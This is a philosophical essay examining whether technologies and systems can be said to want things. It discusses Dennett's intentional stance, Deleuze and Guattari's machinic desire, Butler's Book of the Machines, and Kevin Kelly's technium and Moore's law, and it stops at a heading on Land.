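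Dennett openly accepted a drawback of his own account, which is that it can leave unsettled what a system's states mean. If someone tosses a lead pellet at a frog, the frog may swallow it. We could say that the frog's eye wrongly signalled a fly, or that it correctly signalled a small, dark, moving object and the mistake came later. If both interpretations explain how the frog works equally well, Dennett thinks no further fact decides between them, as with the rival interpretations of Ella. The same must then hold for claims about what a frog or a vending machine wants.

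### Reasons that nobody had

Soon after a cuckoo chick hatches in another bird's nest, it tries to roll the other eggs over the edge. It does this for a good reason, since its foster parents will then bring all their food to it. The chick surely doesn't know this, and neither did anyone else when the habit evolved. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale, which explains why a trait exists by how it is useful, even though nobody ever thought of that reason.

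For Dennett, whether the reason also belongs to the chick is a matter of degree. A murderer who knows exactly what he is doing and why is at the other extreme. Bennett's unity condition would give us some grounds for saying that the chick wanted its rivals gone if it tried various ways of getting rid of them, but not if it only ever made one movement in response to one kind of contact.

Looking for a free-floating rationale can also lead to predictions. Many animals have nerve cells that respond to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Valentin Braitenberg asked what in nature would look like that. Unlike plants and landscapes, another animal does when it faces you, so he concluded that the cells in effect signal that someone is looking at you. If so, an animal should react at once when they fire, and fish do turn towards the source and prepare to flee.

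Dennett later called what the chick has competence without comprehension, the ability to do the right thing without understanding why it is right. He traced the idea to Darwin, whose critic Robert MacKenzie complained in 1868 that the theory put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of a wise creator. Dennett thought MacKenzie had described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd. Alan Turing similarly showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what numbers are. *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image* (Boda, 2022) quotes a January 2020 interview in which Dennett applied the idea to a lion hunting a gazelle, the ribosomes that build proteins in a cell, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, saying that none of them knows the reasons for what it does.

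How much this explains about people is more controversial. In *I've Been Thinking by Daniel Dennett*, a review of Dennett's memoir, O'Grady interprets him as saying that comprehension is hardly different from the competence it grew out of. She notes that many people who accept the evolutionary story would still ask how conscious awareness arises from physical behaviour. The cuckoo example doesn't depend on the answer, since it doesn't assume that natural selection is aware of anything.

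Dennett claimed that natural selection "appreciates" reasons, and he defended this against an argument from the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg. A biochemistry textbook said that an enzyme involved in making proteins "corrects its own errors", and Rosenberg compared such sentences with sentences about minds. King George IV wondered whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*, but he didn't wonder whether Scott was Scott, although "Scott" and "the author of *Waverley*" name the same man. The sentence about the enzyme, however, stays true whatever name we use for the molecule it removes. Dennett agreed, but said that the choice of description matters again when we ask why the enzyme exists, because selection favoured it for removing errors and not for anything else that was true of the molecules it removed.

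This argument shows less than Dennett wanted, because ordinary causal explanations work the same way. Suppose a bridge collapses under a heavy red lorry. It collapsed because the lorry was heavy, not because it was red, but nobody would say the bridge appreciated a reason. The argument supports the claim that enzymes and hearts have functions, but it doesn't establish that the process that produced them wants anything.

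### Who benefits

Dawkins used the word "meme" for anything that people pass on by copying, such as a tune or a way of making pots. Dennett took up the idea in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and also discussed the lawyer's question *cui bono?*, or who benefits? The answer isn't always the obvious one. When someone with a cold sneezes, the virus may benefit more than the patient. Likewise, a tune may spread because it is hard to forget, even if everyone who hums it finds it annoying.

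Dennett joked that a scholar is just a library's way of making another library, adapting Samuel Butler's line that a hen is an egg's way of making another egg. We normally say that scholars use libraries to write books, but we can also treat the scholar as the means and ask which features of books get them read, cited and copied.

The reversal is informative when the meme and the person have different interests. A chain letter that promises good luck to anyone who forwards it does nothing for those people, and we can explain the promise only by its effect on the number of copies. A good bread recipe also spreads, but the bakers' interest in bread already explains why it spreads, and adding that the recipe "wants" to spread predicts nothing more. Someone could accept the joke about libraries without knowing which of these cases it resembles.

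Memes also help Dennett explain how people came to understand reasons that were once free-floating. The Economist's *How humans became intelligent* summarises his 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, as arguing that words and other memes let people represent things explicitly, question themselves and become designers who knew what they were doing. An engineer can therefore know the reason for a new valve she designs, though nobody knew the reason for the first heart valve when it evolved.

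### Whether this is still the intentional stance

In the 1986 essay, Dennett took the intentional stance towards natural selection and wrote about what "Mother Nature" had in mind. In a 2017 passage quoted in Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021), he wrote that the biosphere is "utterly saturated with design" and that the design stance explains and predicts its features. The difference between the two stances matters because only the intentional stance attributes wants.

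Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* that Dennett used the term "design stance" in two ways. In what they call the teleological design stance, we assume only that a thing has a purpose and that its parts have functions. In what they call the intentional designer stance, we also assume that a rational agent designed it for reasons. Dennett seems to adopt the first when he points out that someone can buy an old iron as a doorstop, or anchor a boat with a mainframe computer, whatever the makers intended. He seems to adopt the second when he discusses how programmers designed a chess computer, or when he talks about Mother Nature.

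As Vermaas and colleagues note, biologists don't strictly need Mother Nature. They can explain the cuckoo chick's shove by assuming that it serves to remove rivals and checking whether this predicts when the chick will shove. Even if we do invoke Mother Nature, we attribute the wants to her rather than to the chick. Similarly, from the intentional designer stance, a hammer has a purpose because a toolmaker wanted to drive nails, but the hammer itself wants nothing. With a chess computer, by contrast, we predict the moves by attributing a want to the machine itself.

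Dennett's account of selection justifies attributing functions to a very wide range of artefacts, including functions that come from users rather than makers. But to say that an artefact has wants of its own, we still have to show that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour. A two-bitser in Panama has a new function, but we can predict everything it does from the size, weight and metal of the coins.

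The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker thought that the design stance was unstable. A radio malfunctions, she argued, only relative to what its designers or users intended. If the same is true of a diseased heart, facts about its design depend on the intentional stance and not on evolution alone. Otherwise, Dennett can no longer treat organisms and artefacts alike. He could reply that both are judged by a standard, which for a heart is what earlier hearts did that helped their owners survive, and for a radio is what somebody wanted from it. Veit reports wide agreement among philosophers of biology that a history of selection can give traits purposes in this way. He is much more doubtful about describing organisms, or selection itself, as making choices. Peter Godfrey-Smith calls such descriptions a trap, while Dennett defends them as harmless until someone produces bad examples.

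### Parts with needs of their own

Late in his career, Dennett revised his account of what a mind consists of. His early strategy was to divide a clever agent into a committee of less clever ones, and to divide those again, until he reached agents so simple that a machine could do their work. He had assumed that neurons were simple enough. In his answer to Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About* (2008), he said he had stopped at least one step too early. Neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, as their single-celled ancestors did. He wrote that a system whose internal economy contains no risks or opportunities "doesn't have to care", whether it is made of silicon or organic molecules.

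The anthropologist Terrence Deacon gave Dennett a theory to go with this thought. In a 2013 review quoted in New Savanna's *Has Dennett undercut his own position* (2015), Dennett reported Deacon's complaint that computational theories of mind cover only "basically parasitical systems", artefacts that depend on a user for their energy, maintenance, interpretation and reason for existing. Dennett took up the idea in his 2017 book, where he said that neurons are more "enterprising" than the obedient clerks he had once imagined, and that computers suppress exploration and improvisation at every level (quoted in Gessell and De Brigard, *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, 2018).

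New Savanna objects that Dennett can't accept this and keep memes, because he had compared words to computer apps, which are the kind of dependent system Deacon had in mind. But genes also depend on cells for energy and copying. If dependence ruled out talk of who benefits, it would rule out selfish genes along with memes. Asking who benefits requires only that some variants get copied more than others, not that they care about being copied.

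In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) went further, arguing that cells and tissues are agents with agendas, though unthinking ones. Their reason was partly practical. According to El Dispensador's *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), they warned that bioengineers who try to micromanage cells "like dumb bricks" will fail to build working organs, because cells use information to decide where to go and what to stick to. A single cell's goals extend only about as far as the cell itself, while tissues, organs and animals can pursue larger ones. SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) points out that they did not claim simple agents are conscious.

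These later views seem to conflict on artefacts. Conscious Entities' *Dennett recants* (2017) takes the 2017 book to imply that computation alone can't produce consciousness. In the comments, Scott Bakker replied that for Dennett a neuron's aims were only "real enough", in the sense of *Real Patterns*. Dennett's statements in 2020 support Bakker. In the January interview excerpted by Boda, he said that the intentional stance applies only to living agents and to non-living agents that they have made. That covers chess computers but excludes lightning, which he had once been willing to include. In a passage reproduced by Mind Matters (2020), he and Levin said that we should look past "irrelevant details of the materials or backstory" of an agent and consider the scale of its goals.

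Under this change, artefacts still have wants in Dennett's original sense, because a chess computer is as predictable as it ever was. But if a genuine mind also needs parts that care, reliable prediction can't be "all there is" to having beliefs and wants. The 2017 suggestion is the kind of condition on inner workings that would rule out Block's conversation machine. Dennett doesn't seem to have acknowledged how badly this suggestion fits his earlier claim.

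The condition can't apply at every level, either. Dennett accepted that the proteins inside a neuron are "motiveless automata", so a neuron's needs must arise from parts that need nothing. If this can happen in a cell, we need a reason why it couldn't happen in a machine. Deacon proposes that needs begin when two processes, each of which would run down on its own, slow each other's decline. *Desire homuncularism*, a paper that builds on this theory, concedes that nothing in principle prevents a non-living system from working that way, though AlphaGo and ordinary thermostats do not.

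The paper also gives a test for whether a system's wants come from its parts, and applies it to a corporation and a volunteer club. When a typical corporation replaces an employee, it goes on pursuing profit as before. When a club gains or loses members, its goals shift, because they are a compromise among what the members want. Someone could satisfy the corporation's goal on paper by changing the numbers in a spreadsheet, but fooling the club would require fooling each member. By this test, the corporation doesn't really care about anything, even though the people who work for it do.

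## Deleuze and Guattari's account of desire without a subject

Dennett, Searle and Deacon disagree about what a system needs before it can want something, but they all look for a system that does the wanting. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and Guattari instead argue that desire comes before anyone who has it, and that a person who says "I want" is one of its products.

They wrote the book mainly against psychoanalysis. Guattari worked at La Borde, a psychiatric clinic, and both thought Freud and his followers explained far too much by the child's relations with its mother and father. In their view, Freud had discovered that the unconscious produces things, as a factory does, but had then turned it into a theatre in which every desire stands for some member of the family.

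### Desire as production

Most people think that to want something is to lack it. A thirsty man has no water, and his thirst ends when he gets some. Deleuze and Guattari trace this idea to Plato, who they say made philosophers choose between production and acquisition, and classed desire as acquisition. If to desire something is to try to acquire it, we can desire only what we lack.

Kant came closer to Deleuze and Guattari's view when he defined desire as a faculty that brings objects into existence by representing them. But he illustrated this with superstitions, hallucinations and fantasies, because he thought that only ordinary physical causes could produce a real object. According to Deleuze and Guattari, psychoanalysts made the same concession when they took desire to produce fantasies. This view implies two worlds, a real one that lacks the desired object and an imaginary one that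 contains it.

Deleuze and Guattari agree with Kant that desire produces things, but they think that the things are real. "Desire does not lack anything; it does not lack its object," they write, though it does lack a fixed subject. If a town builds a railway to the coast, they would look for the desire in the building itself, as rails, coal, loans and labourers that had little to do with one another start to work together. On the usual view, the desire belongs to the townspeople, who feel the lack of a fast route and build the railway to get one. Deleuze and Guattari hold that social production, which includes building railways, simply is desire at work under particular historical conditions.

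Hunger is an obvious difficulty for Deleuze and Guattari. They expect someone to object that we are not green plants and so have to eat, and they dismiss this as something the poor never say. They argue that societies create and organise lack, as when the dominant class in a market economy keeps people afraid of going without even when there is plenty. This is plausible for much of what people buy, but not for hunger, since a wild animal belongs to no economy and still starves when it can't find food. Someone could still accept that desire makes connections while admitting that a hungry animal lacks something.

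Deleuze and Guattari also had a political reason for locating desire in social arrangements. The psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich had asked why so few starving people steal and so few exploited people strike. He rejected the idea that the masses had supported fascism out of ignorance, and concluded that at a certain point they had wanted it. Deleuze and Guattari thought this was his best insight, but that he lost it by separating rational production from irrational fantasy and leaving psychoanalysts only the fantasy to study. On their account, flags, armies and banks can be part of what people desire, rather than a disguise for something that happened in the family.

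### Flows and cuts

Deleuze and Guattari call the units of this production desiring-machines. A desiring-machine draws on one flow and cuts into another. A baby's mouth at the breast cuts off a flow of air and sound while it draws on a flow of milk. As a technical example, they mention a handyman who diverts a stream. If he uses the water to turn a wheel, his channel draws on the stream and cuts into the flow that used to reach the meadow below.

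Deleuze and Guattari compare a machine to a ham slicer that takes portions from an endless ham. The ham is endless only from the slicer's side, because whatever supplies one machine also cuts into another flow. The mouth takes milk and supplies the stomach, and the stomach supplies the intestine. The milk may have come from a herd of cows, which took grass from a field. One can keep adding "and then" in both directions, so a desiring-machine never exists on its own.

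Deleuze and Guattari insist that they use the word "machine" literally. They define a machine as a system of cuts, and a mouth fits this definition as well as a ham slicer does. But the definition doesn't yet explain why we should call either of them desiring.

Deleuze and Guattari describe the subject as a residue, left over after a machine has taken its portion, that appears "alongside the machine". Someone who enjoys the sucking emerges from it, and someone slightly different emerges from the baby's next state, so nobody is there beforehand to decide to want milk. Dennett would instead start with the baby, treating it as the system to be predicted and asking what it ought to want.

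### Butler's clover and steam engines

Deleuze and Guattari took their argument for treating bodies and engines alike from Samuel Butler, whose line about the hen and the egg Dennett adapted. In Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller discovers a country where people have got rid of their machines and keep only the remains, in a museum. The traveller explains their reasons by quoting a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". According to *Maskinisk darwinism* (Eriksson, 2009), a study of Butler and Deleuze, the treatise grew out of articles Butler wrote in the 1860s while farming sheep in New Zealand, soon after reading Darwin. Its imaginary author warns that machines are evolving faster than any living thing has, because people improve them and the machines don't have to struggle against one another.

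Butler's author argues that people can belong to the reproductive system of steam engines, so the fact that machines can't reproduce by themselves doesn't show that they can't evolve. Red clover can't reproduce by itself either. Only the bumblebee can carry its pollen, and we count the bee as part of the clover's reproductive system. Each of us also grew from microscopic creatures that were quite distinct from us, and we count those as part of our own reproductive system.

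Butler then attacks the assumption behind the objection, that anything that reproduces must do so from a single centre. He argues that we assume this because we see an engine as one thing when we have one name for it, and because we know that our own limbs form an individual that grew from a single centre. But a complicated machine, he writes, is really "a city or society". Specialised machines each breed only one kind of part, and a separate department combines the parts into an engine. The more advanced machines therefore have many parents instead of two.

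In *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari use the passage to settle an old dispute between mechanists and vitalists. Mechanists explain how an organism works by treating it as a machine with a fixed structure, but they can't explain how it came to exist, because a machine doesn't assemble itself. Vitalists hold that a living thing has its own unity, and that machines are only extensions it uses for its own ends. Both views keep desire outside the machine. Mechanists treat it as an effect of mechanical causes, while vitalists treat it as the source of the aims that machines serve.

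Butler seems at first to offer one argument to each side. His treatise suggests that even our most spiritual experiences may be disturbances in a series of tiny levers, which supports the mechanists. It also describes man as a "machinate mammal" whose limbs lie about the world, detached from his body. On this view a spade lengthens the arm, and a train is a huge foot that five hundred people share. Butler jokes that only millionaires have a full set of limbs. Deleuze and Guattari take the joke seriously, saying that machines are the limbs of a society and that poverty deprives people of them as if by mutilation.

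Deleuze and Guattari think that Butler pushes the vitalist and mechanist arguments so far that they stop conflicting. If the reproductive system of clover includes a bee, an organism is not the self-contained unit that vitalists take it to be. If an engine is a city of parts with separate ancestries, it doesn't have the single structure that mechanists rely on. It no longer matters whether we call machines organs or organs machines, because both are collections of parts that work by connecting with parts of other things. Deleuze and Guattari conclude that the machine is inside desire, and that the subject is off to one side rather than containing desire.

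Butler's argument succeeds against the sceptic. Reproduction does not require a single self-contained parent, and a biologist could agree without having any opinion about desire. The further conclusion about desire is much less secure. A bumblebee visits clover for food and knows nothing about seeds, whereas engineers draw up plans for the next engine and intend to build it. Engines may still reproduce through people, but the engineers may be the only ones who want them to. Deleuze and Guattari would answer that an engineer isn't a self-contained unit either. That may be so, but dividing an organism or a machine into parts doesn't show that the connections between the parts desire anything. To get that result, they have to define desire as the making of connections, and Butler gives no argument for the definition.

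### The wasp, the orchid and the assemblage

In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), the sequel to *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari replaced the clover with the orchid, whose flower can look and smell like a female wasp. A male wasp that tries to mate with the flower picks up pollen and carries it to another orchid.

A biologist would call this mimicry. Deleuze and Guattari accept the description up to a point, but they think it treats the orchid and the wasp as two complete things, one of which copies the other. They point out that the wasp has also become part of the orchid's reproductive system, and that the orchid has taken over signals that wasps use to find mates. They call this a capture of code and say it "deterritorialises" both, meaning that it takes each out of its usual setting and puts it to use in another.

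The two species evolve together although neither descends from the other and they have almost nothing in common. Deleuze and Guattari compare this with research on a virus that had links to the DNA of both baboons and certain domestic cats. A family tree can't show such a link, because its branches only divide. Deleuze and Guattari prefer the image of the rhizome, an underground stem like that of couch grass, which has no trunk and can connect with others at any point.

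Deleuze and Guattari call an arrangement like that of the wasp and the orchid an assemblage. It consists of unlike parts, human and non-human, that work together without a single controlling centre. They argue that even a puppet, which seems to be controlled by its puppeteer, has no such centre. They say that its strings lead to the puppeteer's nerve fibres, which form another web, and that no point in that web controls everything else.

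Tools are a more useful example. Eriksson explains that people used the same implements for farming and fighting over long periods, so whether an implement is a tool or a weapon depends on what it works with. In the hands of a mounted warrior, it works with a horse, a rider and a certain speed, while in a field it works with steady, repeated effort against the resistance of the soil. This is why Deleuze and Guattari say that the assemblage comes before the particular weapon. In a book on Kafka that Eriksson quotes, they similarly argue that a machine is technical only as part of a social machine that has men and women among its gears.

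Deleuze and Guattari put desire in the assemblage too. In a passage that Eriksson quotes, they call assemblages compositions of desire and say that all desire is assembled. On this view, a cavalryman's desire to charge exists only together with the horse, the weapon and the other riders. This is the most persuasive form of their position, because someone who had never heard of riding could hardly want to charge on horseback. Dennett similarly argued that nobody without language could want a two-egg mushroom omelette. But he still thought that the diner had the desire, and a desire's dependence on equipment doesn't show that it belongs to the equipment.

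### What artisans follow

Techniques such as metalworking can last for thousands of years, while assemblages come and go. Deleuze and Guattari explain this continuity by the machinic phylum, a lineage of materials and techniques that artisans follow. In biology, a phylum is a major branch of living things, but the machinic phylum is both natural and artificial. Metal is their favourite example because it can melt, flow and harden into a new shape, then melt again.

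Deleuze and Guattari mean "follow" literally. In *A Thousand Plateaus*, they contrast following a material with reproducing a form. Someone who reproduces a form wants the same result every time and treats differences between pieces of material as a nuisance, while someone who follows a material looks for those differences, as a carpenter does when he splits a log along its grain. The journeymen who built the Gothic cathedrals travelled from site to site, laid out their work on the ground and cut each stone by squaring it. The architects who later took charge drew plans on paper away from the site and had the stones cut from templates.

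This contrast draws on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who criticised the ancient idea that making something means imposing a form on passive matter. Deleuze and Guattari add that this idea owes less to workshops than to societies in which some people govern and others obey. Smith (2024), in *Deleuze and Technology*, links Simondon's criticism to the common belief that a maker must have a mental image of the finished object. He challenges this belief with Gary Tomlinson's work on prehistoric hand-axes, which suggests that the axes themselves passed on the sequence of steps for making more of them, without anyone needing a conscious plan. Dennett would have called this competence without comprehension.

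Deleuze and Guattari took from the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan the idea that techniques evolve much as living things do. He described a universal tendency that takes different forms as it passes through different human groups and their techniques. He also thought people came to have techniques because walking upright freed our ancestors' hands to grasp and make things. Their mouths, no longer needed for grasping, were free to speak. Smith notes that Leroi-Gourhan thought tools extended movements such as gripping and striking, whereas some earlier writers had regarded them as copies of organs.

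Deleuze and Guattari turned his distinction between hand and mouth into two sides of every assemblage. *Deleuze, Technology, and Thought*, an earlier version of Smith's article, gives their names for these as "machinic assemblages of desire" and "collective assemblages of enunciation". For a railway, the first would include engines, track, coal and drivers, and the second timetables, orders and safety rules.

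The idea of a phylum can easily suggest that technology has plans of its own. Deleuze and Guattari write, in a sentence Eriksson quotes, that the phylum selects and even invents technical elements by means of assemblages. Eriksson takes this to mean that the phylum follows its own selective principles and works autonomously. But Deleuze and Guattari also say, in another passage he quotes, that assemblages invent phyla, so the influence runs both ways. On a more modest interpretation, the properties of metals limit what metalworkers can do and suggest new things to try, and the metalworkers' discoveries open up further possibilities. This is true of most crafts, and it does not require the metal or the phylum to want anything.

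Smith cautions at the start that Deleuze "never explicitly developed" a philosophy of technology. Smith himself offers eight concepts as a tentative start on one, several of them drawn from other people. He takes from the philosopher Michel Serres the idea that human tools have entered their own evolutionary history, which moves faster than that of our bodies, and he borrows the word "technium" from Kelly. Nick Land and David Roden, who also use Deleuze to write about capital and technology, are building on his work too, not just reporting it.

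### What the word "desire" adds

The opening pages of *Anti-Oedipus* present everything as a machine, including stars, rainbows and mountains. If whatever connects also desires, then both a railway and a heap of gravel with rain running through it desire. Saying that a technology desires would then not distinguish it from anything else, whereas Dennett had a reason for excluding the lectern from the things that have desires.

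Deleuze and Guattari are aware of a version of this problem. They call the energy of desiring-machines libido, and they admit that the term seems "extremely arbitrary", since it is hard to see how one energy could be sexual both inside atoms and across whole societies. They do not want to replace Freud's libido with a vague cosmic energy that could turn into anything. They answer that sexuality is everywhere, for instance in the way a bureaucrat fondles his records or a businessman makes money circulate. But these examples all involve people, who may well get some satisfaction from what they do, so the examples give us no reason to say the same of a steam engine or a protein.

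A follower of Deleuze could reply that the objection rests on the wrong question. Smith observes that Deleuze and Guattari wanted people to ask how a concept works, not what it means. In the same spirit, we should ask which parts work together, what each takes from the others and where the flow stops, rather than whether a technology desires, since the answer to that is always yes. A concept can apply to everything and still be useful. Every physical object has mass, for example, but objects have different amounts of it. Asking these questions about the railway would lead us to lenders, coal seams, passengers' habits and safety rules, and we would probably stop talking about "technology" as if it were one thing.

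A follower of Deleuze and Guattari could add that this approach avoids explaining things by goals. They argue that something can have a purpose only if the process that makes it differs from the way it works. A hammer can have a purpose because making it in a factory is a different process from driving nails with it. In a desiring-machine, forming and working are the same process, so these machines "represent nothing, signify nothing" and have no aim.

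Deleuze and Guattari's account does not support the sentence "technology wants to spread", which attributes a goal to a single subject. Their desire is a fifth sense of "want", distinct from a feeling, a representation of a goal, behaviour that looks goal-directed, and a function like that of a doorstop. It is perhaps the furthest of the five from ordinary use.

The reply is good advice about what to study. It helps explain why the same blade is a tool in one place and a weapon in another, and why a botanist who wants to understand the orchid has to study wasps. But the connections alone explain both cases. If we delete the word "desire" and describe how the orchid depends on the wasp, we lose no information about either. The comparison with mass also fails, because physicists can measure mass, while Deleuze and Guattari offer no way to tell whether one assemblage desires more than another.

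Deleuze and Guattari make a more substantial claim when they apply the word "desire" to people. When they say that a crowd desired fascism, they deny that it was merely deceived, and historians can look for evidence for either view. There is no similar dispute about the orchid, since nobody claims it was deceived into attracting wasps.

It is also hard to say where an assemblage ends. The orchid depends on the male wasp's attraction to female wasps, so perhaps the females belong to the assemblage too, along with whatever they eat. One could test whether something belongs by removing it and seeing what changes. If the bumblebees disappeared from a valley, its red clover would stop setting seed, so the bees are part of how the clover reproduces. But this is an ordinary test of cause and effect, and its result would be the same whether or not anyone described the relation between clover and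 bee as desire.

The account offers no predictive test. Deleuze and Guattari say that desiring-machines work only by continually breaking down, and that their misfirings are part of how they function. They discuss Joey, a boy treated by the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim. Joey could eat, sleep and defecate only when he was plugged into imaginary machines with motors, wires and lights. They consider the objection that such a life shows the destruction of desire, and answer that the machine is still desire, even when something has diverted or frustrated the whole process. So the description fits whether a machine runs, stalls or falls apart. If a thermostat in working order left the room at 12 degrees, that would count against the claim that it wanted 20, whereas a railway could expand, go bankrupt or rust away and still be a desiring-machine.

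Deleuze and Guattari were not trying to predict behaviour, so they might not have minded this. But someone who cites them to support the claim that technology wants to spread would still need evidence that it tends to spread despite obstacles, and that talking about its wants helps to predict when it will.

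## Technology and capital described as agents

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, offered evidence that technology tends to develop in certain directions regardless of what people want from it. In *What Technology Wants*, an essay on The Technium, the blog where he developed his 2010 book of the same name, he begins with a dog that wants to go outside and works down to bacteria. A bacterium drifts towards food without knowing that it needs any, but Kelly still says it wants food. If wanting requires so little, he argues, the whole system of technology can want things too. He calls this system the technium and includes in it laws, institutions and works of art as well as dams, factories and computer chips.

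### How literally Kelly means it

Kelly says that the technium is not conscious, "at this point". He uses the word "wants" to mean tendencies, which he thinks any large system acquires when its parts reinforce one another. For instance, power stations need coal and mines need electricity, so the growth of each helps the other grow. He compares the technium to a large machine that "wants" to stall in certain conditions. In a talk at the book's launch, he said that technology wants things the way a plant wants light (Kelly and Myers, 2010, *What Technology Wants*, Carnegie Council).

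The two comparisons support different claims, because a potted plant bends back towards the window if you turn it round, whereas an engine that stalls in damp weather does nothing to bring about a stall on a dry day. A better example from the talk is a robot at Willow Garage, a robotics laboratory, which could find a socket and plug itself in. When Kelly stood between it and a socket, it was clear to him that it would find a way round. The robot is an intentional system in Dennett's sense. To put the technium in the same class, Kelly would need to show that technology gets back on course after something blocks it, not just that it has moved in one direction.

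In places he requires even less of a thing before saying that it wants something. He cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion that a particle chooses when it decays. If radioactive decay satisfies a want, so does any other event, and we have no reason left to deny that Dennett's lectern has wants.

Reviewers have found it hard to tell how literally to take Kelly. In a 2010 review with the same title as Kelly's book, *What Technology Wants*, Reagle concluded that Kelly means the title literally, "or nearly so". Kelly called technology "selfish and slightly autonomous" in *Big Systems* (2010), a newsletter announcing the book. A writer in an ArtsJournal exchange (2010) suspected that the idea that technology has wants draws attention away from what people want, which isn't always noble.

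Reagle's main complaint is that Kelly hardly engages with decades of earlier argument about whether technology determines its own course. Kelly's essay doesn't mention Dennett or Deleuze either, so anyone who reads it as an application of the intentional stance is supplying an argument Kelly did not make there.

### Simultaneous inventions and the direction of evolution

Much of Kelly's evidence comes from inventors who produced the same device at about the same time. According to the historian David Nye's review in American Scientist (2011), Kelly concludes that something like the electric light bulb was inevitable, though its exact form wasn't. Kelly also points to similar sequences of invention in ancient societies that had little contact with one another.

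Inventors who live at the same time are often less independent than they look. Kelly gives an example in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, a 2009 essay in The Technium. In 1960 the engineer Douglas Engelbart gave a talk on the benefits of shrinking electronic circuits, and Gordon Moore, who later became famous for a forecast about shrinking circuits, was in the audience. Even inventors who have never heard of one another may be working on the same problem with the same components. Once people have good vacuum pumps and electricity, several will probably try to make a wire glow inside an empty bulb. Their knowledge and aims are enough to explain why they invent the same thing at the same time.

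Societies that had no contact with each other would be better evidence, but Nye has counterexamples. The Maya, the Aztecs and the Incas did not develop the wheel, and the Japanese adopted the gun and then gave it up for several centuries. Mesoamerican potters did put wheels on small clay animals, so somebody there had the idea, but a cart would have been much less useful without draught animals. Kelly could accept this, since he says only that technology favours certain solutions "all other things being equal". But other things were not equal in any of these societies, so he can use that qualification to explain away every exception.

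Kelly also draws on biology because he thinks the technium continues trends that began with life. Nye objects that Kelly treats natural selection as if it had a direction, and Reagle notes that Kelly concedes his view of evolution is unorthodox. At the launch, Kelly answered that biologists are slowly coming to accept this view. He said that life began with one type of cell and our bodies now have 250, and that evolution had invented eyes independently 30 times, flapping wings four times and venomous stings about 20 times.

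The rise in complexity is weak evidence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that life began about as simple as it could be, so even random change would eventually produce some more complex organisms. The repeated evolution of eyes is stronger evidence, but it supports the claim that physics allows only a few good ways to form an image. Kelly himself says that physics, chemistry and history limit what evolution can make. Such limits can produce a regular outcome without any want, just as someone wandering at random through a building with one exit will eventually leave by it.

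### What one of the curves forecast

Nye lists thirteen things that Kelly says technology wants to increase, including beauty, freedom, diversity and complexity. He finds the list arbitrary and thinks one could say just as plausibly that technology wants to eliminate human beings. Most of the items are hard to test. For example, Kelly says in his essay on The Technium that technologies tend to become more complex, "though many will get simpler, too".

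Kelly is more definite when he says that technologies tend to become ubiquitous and free. His best example is computer chips, which, according to Moore's Law as he states it, halve in size and cost every 18 to 24 months. In 2009 he argued that any civilisation that discovers microelectronics, even on another planet, will go through something similar, although the rate may differ.

Kelly had good reason to take such curves seriously. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speeds of the fastest aircraft since the Wright brothers, and the curve implied that a machine could reach orbital speed within four years. Nobody then knew how to build such a machine, but the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Moore's Law also outlasted many experts' predictions of its end. In 1978, and again in 1988, IBM scientists predicted it would last ten more years, but IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's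 Law* describes fifty years of success.

These successes came from extending the trend line, which anyone could have done without talking about wants. To add something, talk of wants would have to help us predict when a curve will bend or how fast it will fall. The Air Force's curve did bend. Kelly notes in the same essay that aeroplanes are not getting faster at an exponential rate, and he gives a good explanation from physics, based on the energy that large, fast machines need.

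Kelly concedes that the rate of improvement depends on economics, and his examples support this. IBM increased the density of its disk drives by about 25 per cent a year until around 1990, when competitors forced it to aim for 60 per cent. Over ten years, the first rate gives a ninefold improvement and the second a 110-fold one. Over fifty years, a chip that doubles in power every 24 months improves about 33 million-fold and one that doubles every 18 months nearly 11 billion-fold, so a forecast that doesn't specify the rate is compatible with both outcomes.

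Moore and the engineer Carver Mead, who named Moore's law, thought that the law kept going because people believed in it. The industry published a road map of what suppliers had to achieve and by when, and companies expected to fall behind if they missed its targets. Chris Mack took a similar view in *IEEE Spectrum*'s anniversary report. *Fifty Years of Moore's Law*, by HughPickens.com, quotes him as saying that nothing about the law was inevitable, and that it became a "self-fulfilling prophecy" through the work of engineers and companies.

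Kelly's best reply is that several of these curves began before anyone had noticed them. Magnetic storage had been improving exponentially since 1956, nearly a decade before Moore published his forecast, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil traced the falling cost of calculation back to 1900, through five different kinds of machine. Belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. Mead had already found part of a physical explanation when he calculated that a chip's efficiency rises with the cube of the reduction in its size, so that halving the length of the parts makes the chip eight times as efficient. This explains why engineers gain so much by shrinking circuits, and it does not require the circuits to want anything.

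Kelly also replied in 2009 by asking why, if belief was enough, solar cells and batteries were not improving exponentially too, but by October 2010 he was citing work by Geoffrey West at the Santa Fe Institute which found that they were. He added that across about 2,000 industries the cost of a product falls as the total amount ever produced rises. Kelly took this as further evidence that the curves are inevitable, but it also suggests that prices fall because manufacturers learn from practice. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the product costs about a tenth as much after ten doublings, but the cost stops falling if people stop buying it.

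It is also unclear what would count against Kelly. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to level off eventually, but said we would then measure something else, so Moore's Law, "redefined", would never end. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) likewise describes the law as a fluid idea that changes form and so can't end. That may accurately describe how engineers have used the term. As a defence of the claim that technology wants something, it has the fault Millhouse found in overcomplicated interpretations, because Kelly can choose a new measure whenever the old one stops rising.

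### Land on capital as a self-reinforcing circuit

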